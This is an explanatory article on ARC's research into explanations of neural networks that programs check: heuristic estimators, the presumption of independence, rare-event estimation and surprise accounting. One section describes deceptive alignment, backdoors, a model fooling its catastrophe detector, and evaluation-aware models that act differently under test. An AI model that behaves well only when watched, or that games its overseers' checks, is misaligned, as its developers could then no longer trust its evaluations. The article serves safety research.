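# Explanations of neural networks that are checked by programs and not read by people

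## Explaining a neural network to a program instead of a person

Some researchers want to describe the inner structure of a neural network in a formal language, so that a computer program could use the description to prove or estimate how the network behaves. No person would need to read the description, and it might be as large as the network. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to align future machine-learning systems with human interests, has done much of the work on it.

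The formal description is called the *explanation*, which ARC writes as π. The program that takes it as input is the *checker*, and the precise statement about the network that the checker has to prove or estimate is the *specification*. For example, a specification could state that the network gives the right answer at least 99% of the time on inputs of a certain kind.

### Networks, averages and rare events

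A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network does well on examples, and then they stay fixed. For each input, the network computes new intermediate results, called activations. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a single layer of weighted sums could replace any stack of layers. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step of a sequence and carries activations forward from one step to the next. A transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each position in a text draw information from other positions.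 Nobody picks the weights of a large network by hand, so a developer can train one without knowing why it works.

Any claim about a network's average behaviour depends on how likely each input is, which the input distribution specifies. The expected value of an output is its average over this distribution, with more likely inputs counting for more. When the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of failure.

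Researchers ordinarily estimate an expected value by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. They usually judge an estimate by its mean squared error, the squared gap between estimate and truth, averaged over repeated attempts. For sampling, this error equals the variance of the output (how much it varies from input to input) divided by the number of samples, so taking a hundred times as many samples makes the typical gap ten times smaller. This guarantee holds for any network and requires no knowledge of how the network works inside.

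Sampling stops being useful when failures are rare. If a failure has probability *p*, then *n* random samples contain *np* failures on average, and when *p* is much smaller than 1/*n*, the most likely result is no failures at all. For example, if a failure occurs on one input in a hundred million, a test on a million random inputs will miss it about 99 times out of 100, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service that answers a billion requests daily. A million samples without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million. Squared error also obscures the problem, because estimating the rate as zero gives an error of just 10⁻¹⁶ but doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether the failure happens daily or never.

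### A detector with three conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post about the organisation's work in 2025, describes a scheme for making AI models safer that depends on estimating the probability of rare events. Alongside a model *M*, developers build a catastrophe detector *C*, a program that returns 1 if an output of *M* is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. *C* might consist of several language models that investigate the output at length, which could make it far slower than *M* and too slow to run on every output once *M* is in use. Developers would therefore want to know in advance how often *C* would return 1, which is the expected value E[*C*(*M*(*x*))] over inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*. They could then train against this value, with one process searching for distributions that raise it and another adjusting *M* to lower it. If catastrophes are rare, though, estimating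 the value by sampling is far too slow.

Now suppose that someone looks inside *C* and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. Suppose also that the structure of *M* and *D* shows the three to be independent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others no more and no less likely. Then the probabilities multiply:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

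Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million samples, or 3 million for all three. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. A machine that handles a million inputs a second would need three seconds for the first method and about 32,000 years for the second. A million samples per condition yields only about one hit each, so the estimate is crude. A hundred times as many would bring each rate to within about 10%, and the total would still be negligible beside 10¹⁸. ARC adds that knowing the structure of the conditions themselves might reduce the computation further.

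The checker needs so few samples only because it is given two facts that did not come from counting: the detector is a conjunction, and its parts are independent. If the second is false, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a hidden common cause makes all three conditions true together on one input in a billion. The real catastrophe rate is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Yet each condition would still hold on about one input in a million, and the 3 million samples would almost certainly include no case of the common cause, so the checker's measurements would not reveal that the explanation had left something out.

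The figure also depends on the detector's label, so it leaves out any catastrophe that *C* fails to recognise. ARC treats this as a separate problem, because a model cleverer than its detector could find ways to fool it. The proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input when the model's output looks good but comes from a different mechanism than usual.

### Explanations for readers and explanations for programs

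ARC calls the three-condition case simplistic, and it is also unusual because a person can follow it. Mechanistic interpretability, an established field, aims for explanations that people can understand. Its researchers try to work out which parts of a trained network do what, and they usually explain their findings in words and diagrams. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives an example from a network that recognises images. One neuron responds to curves early in the calculation, another responds to curves later, and a diagram of the weights between them shows how the first feeds the second.

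A human reader can find an explanation of a neural network satisfying while filling in many of its gaps without noticing. For example, an explanation might describe an early curve detector's signal without saying whether another neuron cancels it before it has any effect. Interpretability researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists unless someone has found one. A program needs that assumption written down, either as an established fact or as a default rule for whatever the explanation leaves out. It also needs an explanation it can do arithmetic on, so it can't use "this neuron detects curves" until someone has defined a curve.

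A checker can estimate a network's average output by working through the layers and tracking how activations vary together. A layer with a million activations has about half a trillion pairs, which may be too many to track, so one modest kind of explanation, suggested by ARC, would list the pairs worth tracking. It could also include important relations among three activations at a time. A person could understand any single entry in such a list, but might not be able to understand the list as a whole.

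ARC thinks that neural networks in general consist of mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. An explanation of a network would be written in some formal language and might be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC therefore does not plan for anyone to work out the expected value by looking at the structure. It wants to invent an algorithm that takes the explanation as input and estimates that value. By ARC's account, nearly all other interpretability research seeks a partial understanding for humans, whereas ARC seeks "full, algorithmic understanding".

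In the weak sense used here, an algorithm understands a network if it can turn the network's structure into accurate answers, whether or not any person gains insight. The claim that large networks will be too hard for people to understand is a forecast, which ARC states as a belief. Someone who thinks networks are mostly made of tidy parts that people can name will see less reason to give up on readable explanations.

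Software would probably produce the explanation as well as use it. ARC's rough plan is to start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable numbers and tune them by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train neural networks. The tuning would run in parallel with the network's training, so that the explanation could reflect how the network developed.

### Why tests of behaviour may not be enough

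One reason to go to this trouble instead of just testing the model is that testers cannot produce some inputs. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be too hard to factor. Testers who cannot factor the number cannot produce that input, and random sampling will not find it, even though the weights that recognise the factors are in the network.

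A worse possibility is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing because doing so serves some other goal, and it would act on that goal once it judged that it safely could. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the model would pass them for the same reason. ARC has studied backdoors as an analogy, according to an overview of its research. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a network and that a particular trigger sets off. In deceptive alignment, nobody plants the behaviour, and the trigger is whatever the model treats as a sign that testing is over.

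Current models do suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates models for the British government before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on AISI's findings.

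The 96% makes good results harder to interpret, but it is not evidence that the model is deceptively aligned, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested without cheating. AISI found that two earlier Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew of the evaluation. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 bears more directly on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the audit's main figure, which is that the scoring linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

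A checker that works from a neural network's weights is attractive because, to the extent that it deduces its answer from the network's structure without running it, there is no test for the network to detect.

### A proof, an estimate or a score

Checkers differ in what they return, and so in how far people can rely on their results. The strictest kind returns a proved bound, such as an upper limit on the failure rate or a lower limit on the accuracy. Suppose a checker has proved that each of the three conditions above holds on at most one input in a million. A catastrophe requires all three, so catastrophes also occur on at most one input in a million. Multiplying the three rates to get 10⁻¹⁸ would not be valid, because the conditions might all hold on the same inputs. To prove a smaller bound, the checker would have to account for every way the conditions might overlap.

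Proofs become harder as the network grows, because a proof has to allow for every interaction between the parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and each allowance loosens the bound. For small trained networks, researchers have produced compact proofs, which establish a bound with much less computation than testing every input. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

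A checker that returns an estimate can be less strict. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and computes a best guess on that basis. For example, it would treat the decimal digits of pi as random and estimate that one in ten is 0. For the three conditions, it would estimate 10⁻¹⁸. Further structure can overturn such an estimate, as the hidden common cause would. The hope is that a thorough enough search for structure makes this unlikely. A program that computes estimates in this way is called a heuristic estimator.

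Other checkers score the explanation itself. ARC's version, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation, then adds how surprising the explanation itself is, so a lower total is better. Scores let a program compare many candidate explanations without human help, and searching for unreadable explanations would be very hard without something like them. But a good score doesn't measure how often a catastrophe happens. To find that out, someone still has to use the explanation in a proof or an estimate.

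In all three cases the program checks only what its specification covers. A person who studies the mechanism may notice a danger that nobody thought to specify, which is one reason to have people read explanations. For explanations that only programs read, it is still unclear how much assurance a bound, an estimate or a score can give people who cannot follow the grounds for it, and what those people lose when none of them understands the mechanism.

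## Estimates that take arguments as input and need no proof

A heuristic estimator would treat the decimal digits of π as random, as mathematicians do. Nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that could favour one digit, including patterns nobody has thought of. But mathematicians know of no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others, and they accept that as enough for an estimate.

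A lack of structure is hard to prove because proofs work by using structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give an example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper from ARC. Suppose a complicated function *f* turns each whole number into 0 or 1, with no visible pattern and no lean towards either. The claim is that for every *N* above 100, more than 1% of the values *f*(1), …, *f*(*N*) are 1s. If the values behave like coin tosses, the chance that this fails for at least one such *N* is about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. It could fail only if *f* had some structure that everyone had missed. But a proof would also need some structure, so if *f* has none, the claim is probably both true and unprovable. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suspect that such statements are very common, and that mathematicians seldom encounter them because they work in fields where structure makes proofs possible.

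They also give an example from physics, in which fifteen frictionless balls start on the left half of a billiard table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. If we treat the balls as independent, each is almost equally likely to be on either half after 20 seconds, so the chance that most of them are on the left is 50%. But something as complex as life might develop in a large enough system of colliding particles, and this kind of calculation would then be badly wrong. A proof that the calculation is accurate would have to show that life is rare in that system.

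### The program G

All these estimates treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. ARC calls this default the presumption of independence, and for the probabilities of two events the rule is to multiply:

P(*A* and *B*) ≈ P(*A*) × P(*B*)

The same default applies to averages, where E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] × E[*Y*]. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the rule in a 2012 blog post, and Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists similar informal arguments about Fermat's last theorem, random logic puzzles and Conway's Game of Life. But nobody had a program that could apply the rule to any quantity and any argument.

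A heuristic estimator, which ARC writes as G, is a program that takes a formal expression *Y* and an argument π and returns a number G(*Y* | π), its best guess at *Y* given π. It resembles a proof verifier, which takes a formal statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof establishes the statement, refutes it, or does neither. Unlike a verifier, G always returns an estimate, even with no arguments. It must also accept a set of arguments, Π, because a single argument may not settle the question. One researcher may find a reason to raise an estimate and another a reason to lower it. Like a verifier, G doesn't search for arguments, so the quality of its estimates depends on the arguments others have found.

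Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, show the intended behaviour on a small sum. Let *Y* be the total of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no argument, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it counts as 4.5:

G(*Y* | no argument) = 20 × 4.5 = 90

The argument π₁₀₁ shows that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, so its sixth digit is 5. The other nineteen digits still count as 4.5 each:

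G(*Y* | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

The next argument shows that the sixth digit of √102 is 4:

G(*Y* | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) = 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90

The next two digits are 1 and 9, which change the estimate to 86.5 and then 91. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the true total, 78. The first guess was 12 too high, which is not unusual, because the sum of twenty random digits typically differs from 90 by about 13. An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. If it showed only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the digit could be 5, 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be 92.

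A network's explanation should work the same way. If a further argument shows that two of the catastrophe detector's three one-in-a-million conditions nearly always hold together, the estimate should rise from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 10⁻¹².

### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/ln² *N*, so there should be about *N*/ln² *N* twin pairs up to *N*.

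The chances that *x* and *x* + 2 are prime are related. If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on lowers that chance. For example, a prime *x* above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so *x* + 2 is more likely than usual to be one. Together, the known corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32. The corrected estimate matches mathematicians' counts of twin primes, although when Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had proved even that there are infinitely many.

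The estimate can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the simple formula predicts about one pair of twin primes, and there are four. That is a little unusual, but it is no reason to doubt the method.

An estimate can also be wrong because someone has overlooked a relation, which is much more serious. The same reasoning applied to *x* and *x* + 1 again predicts about *N*/ln² *N* prime pairs, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The arithmetic was correct, but the presumption behind it was false. As the authors put it, the probabilities "quantify only the uncertainty from 'chance'", and leave out the possibility of this kind of revision. The 10⁻¹⁸ for the detector likewise doesn't account for a possible hidden common cause.

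### What a good estimator should satisfy

Anyone can write a program that returns numbers, so ARC needed a way to tell a reasonable G from an unreasonable one. The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- G returns a constant unchanged: G(*c* | Π) = *c*.
- G is linear: G(*aX* + *bY* | Π) = *a* G(*X* | Π) + *b* G(*Y* | Π).
- G respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that *X* ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at or above 0, whatever other arguments G receives.
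- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate alone.
- So does repeating the arguments or changing their order.
- If nothing in Π gives a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, then G(*XY* | Π) = G(*X* | Π) × G(*Y* | Π).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The authors knew of no estimator with all six.

Simple estimators fail on small examples. Suppose that an estimator returns the midpoint of whatever bounds people have proved. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything about. Exactly one of the four products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) is 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each as ½, for a total of 2. A reasonable estimator would give ¼ for each.

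A less obvious failure comes from the presumption of independence itself. Let *X*, *Y* and *Z* have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that someone has worked out that the correlation between *X* and *Y* is 0.9, and likewise between *Y* and *Z*. Nobody has computed the correlation between *X* and *Z*, so a simple default sets it to 0. The average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² then comes out as

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

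A square cannot have a negative average. The mistake was to presume that *X* and *Z* are unrelated when both are closely tied to *Y*. A better default for *X* and *Z* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. This repair is easy for three variables, but the paper leaves open how to make it for relations among many variables at once without an exponential amount of work. For this reason, its best candidate, cumulant propagation, fails to respect proofs. The program could replace every negative answer with 0, but that would throw away the information behind the estimate and break linearity.

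### Arguments that show only one side

The list of six properties omits one that readers might expect, that a valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues leave it out because no estimator could have it. For example, let *A*, *B* and *C* each be +1 or −1, with neither value known to be more likely, so that the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

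Errors caused by bad luck should even out with more arguments, but not if somebody chooses which arguments to give. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more. Someone who wants a high total can prove those nine and leave out the rest, and G will return 109.5. Someone who wants a low total can prove the other eleven and get 58.5. The true total is 78. Neither person has said anything false, so checking each step would not uncover the problem. This differs from false advice, where the explanation itself contains errors.

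The 2022 paper shows that an obvious defence, having two debaters take turns, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it, can also fail. In its example, each term of an infinite sum is +2 with probability ⅓ or −1 with probability ⅔, divided by a slowly growing power of its position. Each term has an expected value of zero, and the sum almost surely converges to a finite value. The debaters add one term to the estimate per turn. The one arguing for a high value adds 2 before the division, while the opponent subtracts only 1. The +2 terms are rarer, so they come from further along the sum and are divided by more, but not by enough to make up the difference, and the estimate grows without limit.

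A second defence is to use only quantities with proved upper and lower limits, which restricts how far an advocate can shift the estimate. The estimate then stays within those limits but may never settle. It is possible to construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, for which someone can always find further true arguments that push the estimate close to −1, and then others that push it back close to 1, without end.

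Knowing how someone chose the arguments would help. If an advocate searched hard for arguments for a high estimate and found only weak ones, that is evidence that the true value is lower. But G receives only the arguments, with no record of the search. Christiano and colleagues can look for better arguments using surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for the computation it contains, but they say this would not stop selective arguments from misleading G.

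Since neither defence works in general, the authors hope for something narrower. For well-behaved quantities, there should be some argument π good enough that the estimate stays close to the same value whatever other arguments are added. Twin primes look like such a case, since an argument that changed the estimate substantially would be a major discovery in number theory. The problem seemed to them to be limited to badly behaved quantities like the infinite sums above, and they say it would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary quantities. Nobody can tell from the theory in advance whether the failure rate of a trained network is well behaved in this sense. This matters because ARC expects software to search for the explanation, and a search that is rewarded for a low failure estimate will favour arguments that lower it, even if nobody intended that.

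### Errors that the estimator cannot foresee

The six properties leave much of an estimator's behavior unspecified. Linearity and respect for proofs have "stood the test of time", according to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on its 2024 paper, but they are too weak by themselves. Neyman found an algorithm that has both properties when it estimates how often a logic circuit outputs 1, but its estimates shift when someone adds arguments that carry no information.

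The 2024 paper looks for a further requirement in the behaviour of an ideal reasoner. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. In the same way, G should not be able to predict its own errors. The first attempt to write this as a formula is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G( G(*Y* | Π) | Π′ ) = G(*Y* | Π′)

The inner G is given all the arguments and the outer G only some of them. In the square-root example, the outer G is given that the first digit is 5 and has to estimate what G's estimate will be after the second digit. The right answer is 90.5, the present estimate. The estimate will fall to 90, but nothing in π₁₀₁ makes a fall more likely than a rise.

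Error orthogonality adds a second quantity, *X*. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then

G( (*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) × G(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

The first bracket is the error in the estimate of *Y*. The formula requires this error to be unrelated, by G's own estimate, to any estimate G could already have made of another quantity *X*. If they were related, adding some multiple of the estimate of *X* would improve the estimate of *Y*, so the estimate of *Y* should already have included that multiple.

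A weakness of both formulas is that G estimates its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by making G recognise expressions of that form and return the required answer, which would make G no better at anything else. It is also hard to design G from a rule whose simplest instance contains G's own code.

The authors therefore replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over a population *D* of similar expressions. They call G accurate with respect to a predictor *X* if

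E[ (*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) × *X* ] = 0, averaged over *Y* drawn from *D*

When *X* is the constant 1, being accurate with respect to *X* means only that the errors cancel out on average. For other choices of *X*, it means that adding a multiple of *X* could not improve the estimate. Suppose *Y* = 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimator returns 3*c*₂. This estimate is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to *c*₁, because adding 2*c*₁ would make it equal to *Y*.

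Accuracy depends only on measurable averages, and linear regression is a standard way to achieve it. Linear regression finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, and the resulting estimate is always accurate with respect to each of them. This method was then tried on two problems.

One problem was to estimate the average product of *n* related quantities that follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The exact answer is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the quantities into pairs, which gives about 650 million terms for twenty quantities. An argument can supply a partial sum by adding up a large batch of terms at once. Regression can weight two partial sums correctly only if the number of terms they share is known. The researchers proved that counting these shared terms is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They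 conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the two sums would be accurate either. Approximate weights are possible, but the method they found can take exponentially long when the partial sums are nearly the same.

The other problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products over all such choices. The presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. In a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent and the row and column estimates are all 0, but the whole-table estimate is slightly above 0. Combining the estimates by regression subtracts a multiple of the whole-table estimate, so the result is negative even though the table has no negative entries. Multiplying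 the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate gives 0 here, and never gives a negative number for a table without negative entries. This is a more natural way to combine the estimates, but it is not accurate in the sense of the formula.

Christiano and colleagues took this as a reason to give up on accuracy as the definition. They also objected that the choice of *D* is arbitrary. To apply the formula to one network, someone would have to choose a population of networks that it belongs to, and errors that cancel out across that population might not be small for that network. They still believed that a good G should have unpredictable errors, but had no formula for this that satisfied them. By then ARC had spent most of the year on a different approach, modelling the statistics of a network's activations directly.

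### Relying on a conclusion that new structure could overturn

Without a finished estimator G, the best evidence on how far to trust such estimates is the record of people who reason this way informally, which is good in number theory. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) samples Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and judges that a convincing argument of this kind could be found for more than three quarters of them. The paper warns against taking the figure too seriously, since without a formal standard no one can check how often someone could argue just as convincingly for something false. It also expresses the belief that mathematicians who notice an unexplained regularity nearly always find a reason for it eventually, which is close to what Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle.

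The presumption of independence predicts that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, very thinly spread. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, but Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

For *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but none does. An identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Taking this into account changes the probability from 1 to 0. For fourth powers, successive corrections changed the estimated chance of a solution from 2.8% to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. Nothing in the original calculation showed which of the two estimates would change so much.

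We should therefore expect the estimate to be accurate only if the arguments include every relation that matters. The longer and more impartially people have looked for missing relations, the more we can trust it. Mathematicians have studied the primes for more than two thousand years, but nobody has studied the weights of a newly trained network, and training may have related its parts in ways that studying the primes doesn't prepare us for.

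Overlooked relations also do the most harm when estimating rare events. On the billiard table, presuming independence correctly implies that the chance of finding most of the balls on the left approaches 50%, but it gives the wrong estimate of the small excess above 50% that remains. It implies that the excess shrinks exponentially with time *t*. But all fifteen balls might start out moving almost straight up and down the table, and then they can stay on the left without ever colliding. The chance of that falls only as 1/*t*¹⁵, so after long enough, this one case accounts for most of the excess. A developer who wants to know the rate of a rare catastrophe needs an accurate estimate of a small quantity like this excess.

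The estimate for the cubes predicted about three solutions with numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which had only a 5% chance of happening if the reasoning was sound, so the search gave some warning of a mistake. Trials would give no such warning of a hidden common cause in the catastrophe detector, because a feasible number of them would almost certainly produce no catastrophe, just as the mistaken estimate predicts.

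## Measuring an explanation by the surprise it leaves

A heuristic estimator is only as good as the arguments it receives, so anyone searching for arguments needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton of ARC proposed in June 2024, is a rule for this that a program could apply. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. An explanation's grade is a sum, and lower is better:

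total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

The first term measures how much must be true of the network, without apparent reason, for the explanation to fit it. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Both are in bits, so a program can add them and compare any two explanations of the same behaviour.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

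Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT on a wire flips the value it carries. The top half combines the eight inputs in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the two results. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every possible input.

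Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, we treat each output as equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise.

No explanation: 0 + 256 = 256 bits

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally well have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE with probability 0.75, so each TRUE output now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

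Final OR gate: 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits

One bit of explanation removes almost 150 bits of surprise. But it is far from a proof, since anyone who knew only that bit would expect a quarter of the outputs to be FALSE.

The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. The eight inputs enter through eight of these pairs, and exactly one wire in each has a NOT. In the seven later pairs, including the one that enters the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs had an even chance of fitting the pattern, so the pattern amounts to 15 bits of surprise.

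It matters because it makes the two halves tend to disagree. At the inputs, paired wires always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation. With no known pattern in the gates, two corresponding gates are equally likely to be of different types, which preserves the disagreement, or of the same type, which removes it on average. After three layers the correlation is −0.125, which raises the chance of a TRUE output to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

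Final OR gate and pattern of NOTs: 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits

This is an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit. The last pattern gives a much larger improvement. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Including this pattern adds 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates, and with it the halves always disagree.

Pattern of all gates: 23 + 0 = 23 bits

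This last explanation is also a proof. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (*A* AND *B*) is the same as (NOT *A*) OR (NOT *B*). Applying this gate by gate shows that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so the output has the form "*X* or not *X*", which is always true. No step presumes independence. The zero in the second term would not by itself make the explanation a proof, since presuming independence also led to a probability of 1 that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has a solution, when it has none.

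A good explanation doesn't have to reduce the surprise to zero either. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input until the output looks random, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

### When to stop looking

A low total may not be the lowest possible, so ARC tests an explanation for completeness by comparing its total with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon, also in bits. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes *k* bits of optimisation. A random circuit with this layout would meet all 23 conditions about once in 8.4 million (2²³) tries. Hilton made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it by De Morgan's laws, and joining the halves with an OR. The 23 bits account for everything he did on purpose, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless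 some further pattern arose by chance. Someone whose explanation totalled 107.17 bits, and who knew how much optimisation went into the circuit, could tell that about 84 bits were still unaccounted for.

Optimisation is much harder to count for a trained network, because training makes many small adjustments rather than a known number of yes-or-no choices. Researchers have calculated surprise totals only for very small trained networks.

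The test also determines when a lookup table counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has memorised which of 1,000 names are on a list, and a coin toss decided whether each name was included. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. That is no better than having no explanation, but nothing else can be expected to do better, because the facts have no pattern. If the list instead held every name in the first half of the alphabet, a short rule would take far fewer bits than the table, and the table would be a poor explanation. ARC concludes that a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. A checker could use the table of random names, at least for the names it lists, though a person would gain no insight from it.

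### Older ways of scoring in bits

Statisticians have long scored models in a similar way. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best model is the one that minimises

|*H*| + |*D* : *H*|

where |*H*| is the number of bits needed to write down the model and |*D* : *H*| is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this penalises memorisation better than a limit on the number of weights does, because a network could in principle hide a whole body of text in the digits of one weight.

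The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a cruder score of the same kind. In bits, it is

(*k*/2) × log₂ *n* + log₂(1/*L*)

where *k* is the number of parameters fitted, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. With 256 data points, each parameter costs 4 bits. The "same or different" choices in the circuit cost 1 bit each because they have only two possible values.

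When a reader of Hilton's post asked how surprise accounting differs from MDL, Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but have different purposes. MDL is used to select a model for a set of data. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, MDL would replace the circuit with a simpler one that always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit and is used to explain why it behaves as it does. This difference matters for safety because a developer has to know about the network that is in use, and a simpler network that agrees with it on all the tests may behave differently on other inputs.

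### What a bit is measured against

Another reader asked why specifying the OR gate takes only 1 bit. Hilton answered that he had chosen, somewhat arbitrarily, to consider only circuits in which each gate is an AND or an OR with equal probability and each wire has an even chance of having a NOT. He calls this population a reference class. If a gate could be any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, specifying an OR would take 4 bits.

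The arbitrary choice of reference class can change which of two explanations scores better. Suppose that only a quarter of wires in the reference class have a NOT. Two paired wires then match with probability 0.625 and differ with probability 0.375, so the pattern of NOTs takes about 16.1 bits instead of 15. The third explanation rises to about 108.2 bits and becomes worse than the second, which hardly changes. The full explanation takes about 24 bits and is still by far the best. The choice therefore matters little when one explanation is much better than the rest, but it can change the order of two with similar scores. It also affects the test for completeness, because the bits of optimisation depend on which circuits count as candidates.

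The parts of a trained language model have no obvious reference class. Hilton wanted to allow explanations that combine several classes or use "subjective" ones, which don't match any exact probability distribution, but he wrote that the core issue was unresolved. It was still unresolved in October 2024, when Christiano and colleagues called for a "distribution-free" way of judging estimates and said they had not found one. Later that year, ARC still described surprise accounting as "an informal framework with many missing details". ARC has since changed its goal to producing estimates at least as accurate as sampling, according to *Heuristic explanations*, a short summary of the research programme.

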